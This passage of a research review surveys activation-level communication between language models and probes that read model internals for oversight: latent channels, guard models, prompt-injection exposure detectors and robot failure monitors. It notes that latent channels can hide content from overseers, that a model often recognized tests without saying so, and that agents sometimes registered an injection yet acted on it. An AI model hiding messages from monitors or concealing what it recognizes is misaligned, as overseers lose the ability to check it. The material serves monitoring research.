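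1. Both models run their newest token through their lower layers.
2. The interface reads the primary's activation, translates it and mixes it into the auxiliary's.
3. Both models run their middle layers.
4. The interface reads the auxiliary's activation, translates it and mixes it into the primary's.
5. Both models run their remaining layers, and each produces a token.

The order of the two exchanges can also be reversed, depending on which layers the interface connects. The mixing rule is the same in both directions:

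$$h_{\text{new}} = (1 - s)\, h_{\text{own}} + s\, f(h_{\text{sender}}), \qquad s = \sigma\big(g(h_{\text{own}})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the translation network, and $g$ is a smaller network that computes the gate $s$, a number between 0 and 1. For example, with a receiver state of 2, a translated state of 10 and $s = 0.25$, the new state is $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 10 = 4$. A gate of 0 would leave the state at 2, and a gate of 1 would replace it with 10. In some versions, each number in the activation has its own gate.

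The gate depends only on the receiver's state, so it can learn when a message is likely to be useful, but at any given step it can't respond to whether the incoming message looks right.

Suppose the user asks, "What is 4 × 3?" As the primary processes the question, the interface changes the auxiliary's activations, and the auxiliary writes a calculator call for 4 × 3. Software runs the call and inserts the result, 12, into the auxiliary's text. The result changes the auxiliary's activations, which affect the primary's. The primary then writes that the answer is 12, although the calculator's output never appears in its input. Between tool calls, the auxiliary writes tokens that mean "wait".

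An exchange also affects later tokens, because the layers above the mixing point compute keys and values from the altered activation, and these stay in the KV cache.

Flamant and colleagues train the interface on ordinary next-token prediction for both models, without specifying what the activations should communicate. But they do have to time the tool call in each training example so that it comes after the primary has processed the necessary information and before it needs the result. They also occasionally leave a calculator call out of the training examples, because otherwise the primary could write blank spaces indefinitely when the auxiliary failed to make a call.

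The gates developed a recognizable pattern. In one word problem, the gate from primary to auxiliary opened on words such as "sum" and "total", while the gate in the other direction stayed nearly closed until the calculator returned its result. An observer could therefore use the gate values to see roughly when the models exchange information, but not what that information is. The auxiliary's tool calls are more useful for learning the content, since they are ordinary text.

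### What the Bicameral results show

Flamant and colleagues connected two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and gave the auxiliary a calculator. Accuracy on arithmetic rose from 36.2% for the primary alone to 96.5%. The 96.5% is the best result from 890 choices of which layers to connect, so it is probably somewhat inflated. But 95.4% of those choices beat the primary alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky choice.

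The primary alone had no calculator, so this comparison combines the benefit of the tool with the benefit of the connection. To find out how much of the gain came from the newly trained interface, Flamant and colleagues trained a version that bypassed the auxiliary, sending the primary's activations through both translation networks and straight back into the primary. This version scored 48.0%, so the extra parameters can account for about 12 of the 60 points gained. Most of the rest requires the auxiliary and its calculator.

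On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 49.6% for the primary alone to 39.1% with the same connected pair, and none of the 890 configurations matched the primary alone. Flamant and colleagues suggest that altering the activations disrupts reasoning that the model already does well. The version without an auxiliary scored 40.9%, which supports this explanation because most of the drop in accuracy occurs even when no second model is sending anything.

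The connection raised accuracy from 12.8% to 17.1% on a harder version of GSM8K with realistic decimal quantities. A simpler interface, which passed activations between identical models without translating them, reached 22.2%.

The other main test was ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house. Here both models were copies of Qwen3-0.6B, and the auxiliary wrote constraints for Z3, a program that solves logic problems.

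| System | ZebraLogic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Primary alone, with written reasoning | 37.5% |
| Interface without the auxiliary | 7.5% |
| Connected pair, 20 training passes, without ZebraLogic's clue style | 10.3% |
| Connected pair, 20 training passes, with that style included | 48.3% |
| Connected pair, 40 training passes, with that style included | 64.7% |

The 64.7% is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. This result shows that a solver's results can reach the primary through activations and help it substantially. The two pairs trained for 20 passes differ only in the style of the clues, but their scores differ by 38 points. The pair trained without ZebraLogic's style still solved 81.1% of new puzzles that resembled its own training puzzles. It had learned to pass on familiar kinds of clue, but this did not carry over to the same kind of puzzle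 worded differently.

Flamant and colleagues also improved their training data by studying the ZebraLogic benchmark. An early version scored 4.1%. Matching the benchmark's format raised this to 20.5%, and adding 11 types of clue that it uses raised it to 64.7%. This is a reasonable way to develop a prototype, but it makes the final score weak evidence of performance on puzzles the developers have not prepared for.

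The experiments also don't show that activations work better than text, because they don't compare a trained activation connection with a trained text connection. When Flamant and colleagues gave one copy of Qwen3-0.6B written instructions for the solver, it made no successful query in 1,000 puzzles and scored 24.6%. But that copy hadn't been trained in the solver's language, and the researchers expect that such training would probably close the gap.

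A larger pair, two copies of Qwen3-4B with access to Python, scored 62.5% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 81.6% for the same model reasoning alone. Even so, specific details of the problem clearly reached the auxiliary model in at least one example. The problem describes a circle of 11 steps on which somebody takes 139 steps, and the auxiliary wrote a correct program containing both numbers, although neither had appeared in its text.

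### Do receivers use what they are sent?

A higher score doesn't by itself show that the receiver used the content of a message. The message might simply put the receiver into a state in which it answers better, whatever the message is about. To separate these effects, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, replaced LatentMAS messages just before they reached the receiver and kept everything else the same. They compared four cases:

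- the original message
- a message that the sender produced for another question in the same test
- a message that the receiver produced for itself, using the same amount of computation
- no message

The difference between the original message and one for another question measures the value of content about the current question. The difference between a message for another question and no message measures the effect of receiving any message of that type. Together they make up the total effect, here in percentage points of accuracy:

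| Model and benchmark | Total effect | Effect of a message for another question | Added by the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

Communication barely changed the 4B model's score on GSM8K because two opposite effects nearly cancelled. Receiving a message about another question lowered the score by about six points, and having the right content recovered most of that loss. On MATH-500, the same model gained 15 points from communication, and more than half of that gain remained when the message was about a different problem.

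The right content doesn't have to come from a second model either. On GSM8K, the 4B receiver did two points worse with the sender's message than with one it produced itself, though the difference could be due to chance. The samples were small, with 60 or 100 questions per model on GSM8K and 60 or 40 on MATH-500, so the individual figures in the table are uncertain. For instance, the 95% confidence interval for the +6.67 runs from 0.42 to 12.50.

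Cheng and colleagues made the same kind of swap on a larger scale, with 500 questions per condition and five repetitions. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 1.52 points higher with the right cache than with the swapped one, while Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with either. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, they could rule out an effect of 2.8 points or more, 2.8 being the average gain over text reported by LatentMAS's developers. On a set of medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with the cache for another question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver needed a normal-looking cache there, but it hardly mattered which question the cache was about.

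In all of these tests, the receiver already had the question and could often solve it alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a test that the receiver couldn't solve alone. The sender saw four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word. The receiver saw one of the words and had to choose the matching name from four options. With the right LatentMAS cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache made from an irrelevant list, it scored 23% to 25%, about what guessing would give.

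When the receiver was given the cache for another question, accuracy fell to about 11%, and about 64% of the answers matched the other question's list. So LatentMAS can pass on exact facts, and the receiver will use them even when they are wrong for its question. Most of the apparent conflict with the benchmark results arises because this information adds little when the receiver could have worked out the answer anyway.

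Other systems did much worse on the made-up names. KVComm, which passes on the cache from only some of the layers, scored about 32% with the right cache and 23% with the wrong one. The released version of Cache-to-Cache scored about 23% with either cache, with no detectable difference, although the receiver was almost always right when it had the facts as text. Cache-to-Cache's benchmark gains don't prove that it passes on the sender's private information, though Cheng and colleagues tested only one configuration of it and don't claim that the gains are false.

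A wrong message can also be worse than none. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, studied models that repeatedly revise a whole draft answer instead of writing it from left to right. They gave each of two agents one fact for a science question and scored one agent's answer. It was right 72.6% of the time without a message, 80.8% with the correct messages and 46.8% with messages from another question.

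The agents exchanged those messages in four rounds. A single message just before the final answer worked better, at 87.8%, perhaps because each agent could first process its own fact without interruption. But when one agent had the code to look up and the other had the table of codes, an early request followed by a reply gave 100% accuracy, while a single late message gave only 10.8%. More frequent exchange therefore helps mainly when one model needs the other's partial result to continue.

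*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, an ICML 2026 study, examines what the hidden states contain rather than what receivers do with them. In a system of four agents working on maths, science and coding questions, simple linear methods could identify both the task a state came from and the agent's role almost perfectly. Most of the available representation space was effectively unused, and the agents' states largely duplicated one another's information. This duplication fits the finding that swapping caches makes little difference on standard benchmarks, and it doesn't contradict the test with made-up names, where the sender had facts that the receiver lacked.

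The states also contained information about whether an answer was correct, most clearly in the middle layers. This information was equally present in a model working alone, so it came from the underlying model rather than the collaboration. If this holds more widely, a supervisor could look for signs of a wrong answer by probing a single agent, and would gain little from connecting the agents.

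## What does reading internal state add to reading outputs?

A supervisor that reads only the transcript depends on the model writing down what matters, and models do not always do so. Claude Opus 4.6 often recognized tests when asked afterwards but rarely mentioned them unprompted. Researchers who read the internal state of language-model agents hope to get earlier warnings, find information that the text does not show, and use less compute than a second language model would need to read the transcript. The evidence that this method uses less compute is good. The other two claims depend heavily on which text monitor the researchers chose for comparison, and several chose a weak one or none.

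### The information ceiling

It is tempting to treat activations as a private record of what the model is thinking. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a short argument against this. Let $O$ be everything the supervisor can see at a given moment, $A$ the executor's activation at that moment, and $Y$ whatever the supervisor wants to predict, such as whether the next tool call will leak data. If the executor computed $A$ from $O$ alone, using fixed weights $\theta$, then

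$$A = f_\theta(O) \quad \text{and therefore} \quad I(Y; A \mid O) = 0.$$

The second expression, the conditional mutual information, measures how much someone who already knows $O$ would learn about $Y$ from $A$. Because $O$ completely determines $A$, this quantity is zero, and any alarm rule $h(A)$ is also a rule on the text, $h(f_\theta(O))$. The best possible rule using the text is therefore at least as good as the best rule using the activation.

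Suppose a transcript contains "17 × 23 = 401", and one number in the executor's activation is high whenever the executor has made an arithmetic mistake. A supervisor can learn that the answer is wrong by reading this number, or by multiplying 17 by 23 and getting 391. Reading the number saves the supervisor some work but adds no information it couldn't get from the transcript.

The saving can matter a lot in practice because the best possible text rule might amount to running a copy of the executor, and real text monitors have limited training data and computing power. A probe can outperform them because the executor has already done the difficult computation. According to Gao, outperforming a text monitor shows that the activations have predictive value relative to that particular monitor. It does not show that they contain privileged information or reveal a hidden intention, and a claim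 that they save data or compute needs a separate comparison at equal resources.

The premise fails when the supervisor cannot see everything that went into the activation. For example, a company using a closed model may not see its reasoning tokens, and an overseer who reads only one of two models joined by a latent channel misses whatever the other one sent. Gao's argument also treats the weights as fixed. An auditor who doesn't know what a model learned in training can sometimes find out from its activations, as when the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues recovered details about invented people from activations on a prompt that contained only a name. But a company that supervises its own agent usually has the full transcript and knows which model it is running, so reading activations helps only if it makes information easier to extract.

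### Stopping doomed runs early

The clearest evidence that reading internal state gives an earlier warning comes from *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to save computation by stopping agents that were going to fail. They ran agents built on three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B) in TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes, and WebShop, where the agent has to buy a product that matches a request. They collected 800 runs for each combination of model and environment.

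After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe reads the activation of the last token of the agent's action and estimates how likely the run is to fail. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the run. This can stop runs that would have succeeded, and the risk grows with the number of checks. If two checks each stop 2% of successful runs, together they stop 2% if they reject the same runs and 4% if they reject different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore set the six thresholds together, searching 46,656 combinations for the one that saved the most tokens while keeping a target share of successes.

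With a target of keeping 95% of successful runs, the probes saved 41.6% of generated tokens on WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, while a monitor that used only behavioural measurements saved 9.9%. On TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 42.2% and 24.8%. Adding the behavioural measurements to the probe brought no further gain in any of the six combinations.

The behavioural monitor was very simple, though. It used five numbers: the average log-probability of the current action's tokens, the same average over earlier rounds, the number of tokens generated, the length of the transcript so far, and the number of earlier rounds in which the environment returned an error. It never read what the user had asked for or what the agent had clicked on. A language model reading the transcript might notice that the agent was looking at the wrong product, but Ruan and colleagues leave a comparison with such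 a monitor for later work. The 32-point gap is therefore useful evidence that activations beat these five numbers, but not a measure of how much reading internal state adds to reading text.

The timing also varied more than the paper's title suggests. On TextCraft, the probes for the two Qwen models already reached AUCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after the first round. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, where the advantage over the behavioural monitor was largest, the probe's AUC was only 0.591 after the first round but reached 0.896 by the third.

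It is also unclear what the early signal consists of. Ruan and colleagues tested each probe on tasks it had not seen in training, but a probe can still learn what hard tasks look like in general. This would matter for oversight, though not for saving tokens, because a supervisor that stops an agent when the task looks hard has not detected any mistake.

The researchers ran the probes on recorded episodes and counted saved tokens, so the effect on waiting time and cost is unknown. They also show that, to be 95% confident that the system will let at least a share $\rho$ of successful runs finish, an operator needs at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln \rho$ successful test runs, even if the system stops none of them. That comes to 149 runs for $\rho = 0.98$ and 299 for $\rho = 0.99$. In ALFWorld, a harder environment, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded so rarely that the system had few successes to calibrate on and saved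 only 1% to 4% of tokens.

### An agent can settle early and still be wrong

Another possible early signal is that the agent has reached a decision. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires the agent to find documents and combine their information into an answer. For each question, the paper compared the ten runs' activations at the fourth step using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It calls high similarity "representational commitment".

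Questions whose runs had more similar activations had less variable run lengths, with a correlation of −0.35. But the similarity of the retrieved text predicted variability better, with a correlation of −0.63. When Mehta and Datta controlled for the similarity of the full text, the correlation for activations fell to an insignificant 0.09. The information ceiling would lead us to expect this. Runs that have read the same documents have similar activations and then behave similarly, and a supervisor can compare the documents without access to the model.

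The signal also doesn't indicate whether the agent is right. Average similarity was 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Linear probes on single runs did no better at predicting correctness, with AUCs between 0.34 and 0.56. The relationship between similarity and stable behaviour disappeared on the harder half of the questions, where a warning would be most useful.

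A monitor built on this signal could still help an operator decide where to spend more effort. Mehta and Datta used three partial runs per question to predict which questions would produce variable behaviour, with an AUROC of 0.81. This method requires running the task several times, so it cannot be used to supervise an agent that gets only one attempt. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy reduced variability by 28% compared with filler text of the same length, but it did not significantly reduce variability compared with the standard agent or improve accuracy.

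### Predicting the next tool call

Tatsat and Shater tested two classifiers, the Tool-Need probe and the Tool-Risk probe, which they propose running just before each tool call. On held-out steps, the Tool-Need probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. About half the steps needed a tool, so guessing would score about 50%.

The Tool-Risk probe's accuracy for GPT-OSS was 90.3%, but a program that always answered "low" would score 88.8%, because 876 of the 987 test calls were low-risk. The probe identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, classed 17 as low-risk, and raised 20 false high-risk alarms. That is clearly better than chance, but a supervisor that allowed every call the probe classed as low-risk would have let through about a quarter of the high-risk calls. The test labels are also approximate, because Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels using groups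 of keywords.

The most practical use of reading internal state may be catching omissions. In replays of recorded runs, GPT-OSS had skipped a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the Tool-Need probe flagged about three-quarters of these skips. It also raised false alerts on 23% of the test steps that needed no tool. That rate might be tolerable if an alert only prompts the agent to reconsider, but not if it stops the agent.

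These results don't show whether a company needs to read activations. Tatsat and Shater compare their probes with output monitors only in general terms, and they rate the monitors' predictive strength as "limited" without measuring it. A text classifier could read the same conversation just before the same step and make the same two predictions. The probes' most important features suggest that it might do well, because they respond to words that are visible in the transcript. Many of the Tool-Need features respond to numbers and formal language, and the Tool-Risk features in Gemma respond to passwords and logins.

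### Harm that a guard model misses

A stronger case for hidden signals comes from *guard models*, which read another system's messages or actions and label them safe or unsafe. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) distinguish harmful content, which is visible in a single message, from unsafe tool use, which depends on how an action relates to everything before it. For example, if a user asks an agent to review an invoice and the agent pays it, the payment may be unsafe even if the vendor and amount are correct.

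One experiment isolated unsafe tool use with pairs of transcripts that had identical messages and an identical final action. The transcripts in each pair differed only in the schema of the tool being called (the formal description of what the tool does and accepts), which lacked some information in one version. Three guard models did no better than chance at giving the unsafe version the higher danger score. The same models correctly ranked more than 70% of pairs that differed in harmful content.

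The difference nevertheless appeared in the guard models' activations. Jiao and Anderson averaged the difference between unsafe and safe activations at each layer, as in the simple probes described earlier, and used the result to rank pairs left out of the calculation. At the best layer, this ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guard models and 98% in general-purpose models. When they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, accuracy fell to near chance, so the signal did not come just from the schema being edited.

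This is good evidence that a model's output can omit something its activations contain. The same information was also available in the text, because the edited schema is part of the transcript, but the guard models failed to use it in their verdicts.

Jiao and Anderson built their own guard, TACIT, on this finding. An unmodified language model reads a finished transcript, and a small classifier judges the transcript from that model's intermediate activations instead of its output. TACIT is a text monitor that never reads the monitored agent's internal state, so it also works on closed agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini in one of the benchmarks. The results below are for TACIT on Qwen3-4B and use macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives safe and unsafe transcripts equal weight.

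| Guard | Average over six benchmarks | Average when each benchmark is left out of TACIT's training |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, the best released guard | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT with a linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT combining several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Same model, fully fine-tuned to write a verdict | 84.2 | – |

TACIT's 24-point lead over AgentDoG is weak evidence for the value of internal access, because TACIT had trained on examples from these benchmarks and AgentDoG was tested as released. When Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned the whole model on TACIT's data and had it write its verdict as text, it scored within two points of the best version of TACIT. On benchmarks that TACIT had not trained on, its lead over AgentDoG shrank to 4.6 points. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, the plain linear probe scored 58.3 on those benchmarks, below AgentDoG.

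TACIT's advantage in speed is more convincing. Training the linear probe took 0.36 hours, against 2.11 for full fine-tuning. A verdict takes 40 milliseconds, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for Qwen3Guard, another released guard, because TACIT generates no tokens.

### Has the agent met a prompt injection?

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a linear probe to the agent's own activations. Before each of the agent's turns, the probe estimates whether the latest tool result contains a planted instruction. The correct answer is "yes" whenever the instruction is present, whether or not the agent then follows it.

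The researchers trained the probes on eight combinations of agent instructions, task environment and attack type, and tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 across eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test data to choose each model's best layer. They also tested probes for two models against two stronger attacks, and AUROC was at least 0.956. AUROC does not measure how many false alarms such a probe would raise at a usable threshold.

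The word "secretly" in the title could mislead, because a planted instruction sits in the tool result, which the supervisor can read, so the information ceiling applies in full. Dong and colleagues mainly compare their probe with a random direction in the activations, which scored 0.46 to 0.59, rather than with a trained text classifier. They also had Qwen3-8B read transcripts from the other models and applied its probe to Qwen's own activations, which worked about as well as probing the model that had produced the transcript. A company that uses a closed agent could therefore run a small open model alongside it and get a similar warning.

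The experiments show a gap between what the models represent internally and what they write. Dong and colleagues examined the written reasoning in 634 turns where the probe had correctly detected an injection. In some, the reasoning never mentioned the risk, while in others the model recognized the risk but acted as if it had not. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would have little evidence of the injection when the risk goes unmentioned.

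This seems to conflict with *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, in which hidden states gave no earlier signal than the written reasoning did. The results probably differ because detecting an injection is a different task from predicting whether the agent will obey it. The injection is already in the tool result before the agent writes anything, so a probe can detect it at once. Whether the agent will obey may still be undecided at that point, and the written reasoning helps predict it. In Dong and colleagues' own data, the attack failed 92.9% of the time when the written reasoning actively resisted the injection. A supervisor with access to both could use the probe to detect an injection and the reasoning to judge how the agent is responding.

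Dong and colleagues also used the probe to trigger a defence. When the probe's score exceeds 0.5, the system begins the model's reasoning with a short warning against injected instructions, and does the same for the next three turns. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in difficult settings, then the share of ordinary tasks completed when no attack was present.

| Model | No defence | Reminder on every tool result | Warning passage on every turn | Warning passage when the probe fires |
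|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |

The protection comes from the warning passage, which works about as well when the system adds it on every turn. The probe lets the system omit the warning when there is no attack, which recovers 6 to 15 points of ordinary task completion. A plain text reminder on every tool result does nearly as well for Qwen3.5-27B without access to activations, but for Qwen3-8B the reminder lets through six times as many attacks.

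### Handing work to a larger model

Reading internal state can also save money by showing when a cheap model is good enough. *Multi-Head Latent Control* (Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attaches two small networks to an unmodified model and feeds them the activations of the tokens it generates. The Capability Head scores whether the model can handle the task. If the score is below 0.8, a larger model takes over. Otherwise, the Resolution Head scores three interventions: asking for more information, calling a tool, and declining to answer. If the highest score is above 0.5, the system carries out that intervention. If not, the model answers directly.

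For example, if the capability score is 0.85 and the resolution scores are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the small model keeps the task and calls a tool. If the capability score is 0.6, the large model takes over regardless of the other scores. The researchers trained the Capability Head by having the small model answer questions and another language model compare its answers with reference answers.

On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the system can choose between a small and a large model at each step. Qwen3-VL-4B alone completed 47% of tasks, and the 32-billion-parameter version alone completed 58% for $2.70. Together they completed 60% for $0.25, with the large model handling 300 of nearly 4,000 calls. A second pair, Qwen3.5-9B and 27B, completed 56% for $0.21, while the 27B model alone completed 59% for $1.49.

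These cost estimates assume the small model is free to run, which is reasonable only if it runs on hardware the user already owns. The AndroidWorld results also compare the combined system only with each model working alone. They show that switching between models saves a lot of money, but not how much of the saving depends on reading activations. A router that reads the small model's written output might make many of the same choices.

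### A text monitor and a probe with the same job

Khan and Khan's Cognitive Companion, which gives a struggling agent written guidance, has two versions that do the same job. In the language-model version, the agent's own model reads the last three steps every second step and writes a short assessment, which takes about 11% of the running time. The probe version checks equally often with no measurable overhead.

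Khan and Khan ran both versions and an unassisted baseline three times on each of six reasoning tasks. They measured the change in answer quality using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Task | Language-model version | Probe version |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Startup design | 0.00 | 0.00 |
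| Consciousness | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Database decision | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | +0.77 | +0.73 |

The probe version averages +0.47 and the language-model version +0.05, but the liar paradox task accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the averages are about +0.16 and −0.09. Both versions lowered quality on the Ship of Theseus, one of the tasks that tend to cause loops, and raised it on algorithm design, a structured task. The table therefore doesn't support Khan and Khan's conclusion that a companion helps on tasks that tend to cause loops and has no effect or does harm on structured ones.

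Most of these differences could be noise, since there were only three runs per condition and no significance tests. The model being tested also graded the answers. In several experiments, quality matched or exceeded the baseline even though the companion never intervened. Khan and Khan tentatively call this a "presence effect", but they list random variation and biased self-grading among the possible explanations. Either seems more likely than an effect from the companion's presence.

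The probe's training labels also came from the language-model version, so it was learning to reproduce a text monitor's judgements. The experiment therefore cannot show that activations reveal problems the text monitor would miss. If the probe works on a larger, independently labelled set of tasks, its advantage would be giving similar judgements without the 11% overhead.

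## Does reading a robot policy's internals help it recover from failure?

Robots make it easier to test whether acting on an internal warning helps. The model that moves the arm, which roboticists call the *policy*, is a separate executor whose activations a supervisor can read while it works. Success is also easy to observe, for example by checking whether the mushroom is on the plate, whereas Khan and Khan had to rely on a language model grading its own answers. In a simulator, researchers can also run the same task from the same starting position with and without an intervention and count the successes.

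Most of this research uses *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and outputs the robot's next few movements.

### SayCan: choosing a skill that is likely to work

SayCan, which Google researchers presented in 2022, is an early example of a planner that uses an estimate from the executor's side. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as finding or picking up an object. For each skill, a language model scored how well it would serve as the next step towards the user's request. A value function, trained alongside the skills, estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product.

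Suppose the user asks the robot to clean up a spill. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" a preference of 0.6 and "find a sponge" a preference of 0.3. No sponge is within reach, so the success estimates are 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

In SayCan, a learned planner sets the executor's next subtask, but it receives only a success estimate and never reads the executor's activations. It chooses between skills and does not correct a movement that is already going wrong. Newer systems read the policy's activations as the arm moves, but most only detect failures.

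### SAFE: a failure score from the last layer

VLAs often fail on unfamiliar tasks. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) cite success rates of 80–90% on tasks from training and 30–60% on new ones. They wanted a single failure detector that would also work on tasks it had not been trained on, and they built it for the VLAs OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST.

At each step, SAFE reads the policy's last-layer activations just before the policy turns them into movements. A step produces several of these vectors, so SAFE first combines them into one vector $e_t$, for example by averaging. In the simpler of its two versions, a small network $g$ scores each step and SAFE adds up the results:

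$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

If four steps score 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the running total is 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.8. A single high-scoring step therefore adds little, but several in a row raise the total quickly. The other version uses an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step, and gives a score between 0 and 1. Training requires only a label for whether each run succeeded, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong.

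The running total also rises in successful runs, so the threshold has to change over time. Gu and colleagues set it with *conformal prediction*, a method that uses past cases to set a limit with a known error rate. They average the scores of successful runs at each step to get $\mu_t$, then add a margin $h_t$ wide enough that a new successful run should stay below $\mu_t + h_t$ from start to finish with probability $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, at most 10% of successful runs should raise a false alarm.

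This guarantee requires new runs to resemble the ones used to set the threshold, which is doubtful for new tasks. On unseen tasks, SAFE raised more false alarms than its target allowed in three of five test settings. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many failures SAFE misses.

In simulation, the two versions of SAFE averaged AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 on unseen tasks. The best other method that used activations reached 0.74 by comparing each step with stored examples from successful and failed runs. The best method that covered all four simulated settings without activations reached 0.71. It had the policy propose ten actions at each step and measured how much the gripper commands varied.

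Using activations therefore gave better rankings on average, but methods that used only the proposed actions ranked best in two of the four settings. SAFE's advantage in speed is clearer, since it adds less than a millisecond per step, while sampling ten actions makes $\pi_0$ about 1.5 times slower and $\pi_0$-FAST about 2.2 times slower.

The detectors performed much worse on a physical Franka arm. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks. SAFE was still the best detector, but none exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 on unseen tasks. They suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. They tested only detection, so the experiments don't show whether stopping the robot or calling a person after an alarm would help more tasks succeed.

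### A correct warning can come too late

An alarm can help only while the robot can still recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured when recovery is still possible in simulation. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten long tasks, of which it completed about half. They then estimated the policy's chance of success at saved moments in these runs by restoring each moment and letting the policy continue from it several times. They define the *point of no return* as the moment after which this estimate stays at 10% or below.

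Their detector reads sparse autoencoder features from the policy's first layer, averaged over the last 40 steps. On 95 runs that they had kept out of training, the results depended heavily on the alarm threshold:

| Threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures detected before the point of no return | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
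| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

The lowest threshold would interrupt most successful runs at least once, and the highest would give no useful warning for two-thirds of the failures. A detector can have this problem despite a good AUROC over whole runs, because failures are easiest to recognize after they have become irreversible. The AUROC was 0.71 before the point of no return, compared with 0.81 over all moments. But the point of no return depends on the policy. Rogers and colleagues estimated it by letting OpenVLA continue alone, so a person or a better controller might still rescue the task after that point.

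Sparse features can also help explain a failure. Rogers and colleagues examined the 30 runs in which one feature was most active and found that 29 had failed. In the recordings, the robot was usually almost motionless next to the object it was supposed to move.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) automates the labelling with a system called MIND. It gives a feature a name from a fixed list, such as "gripper near the bowl", and then tests the name on new runs. Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. If the "gripper closing next" feature is active but the "gripper near the bowl" feature is not, MIND classifies the failure as a decision to close too early rather than an error about where the bowl is. To check that the policy uses these features, Ahmed and colleagues held some of them at a high value. For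 12 of 14 movement features in OpenVLA, the arm then moved in the named direction on at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%.

The named features detected failures of the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ with an AUROC of 0.991, versus 0.988 for the full activations, and raised half as many false alarms. But MIND's alarm is trained on the part of a failed run after the robot has dropped the object or fallen behind schedule. The high AUROC is therefore better evidence that MIND recognizes failures in progress than that it predicts them. Ahmed and colleagues also tested MIND on a physical robot, but MIND has no recovery mechanism.

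### Three systems that intervene

Three systems from 2026 also change what the robot does. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026), the arm retreats and tries again. *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) steers the arm away from places where it has already failed. VLA-TuG, presented in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), predicts the type of failure so that the correction can depend on it.

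| | Backtrack | ProbeAct | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from activations | Probability that the run will fail | Positions of objects | Failure score and failure type |
| Trigger | Probability above a threshold | Rules about how the gripper and object move | Score above a calibrated threshold |
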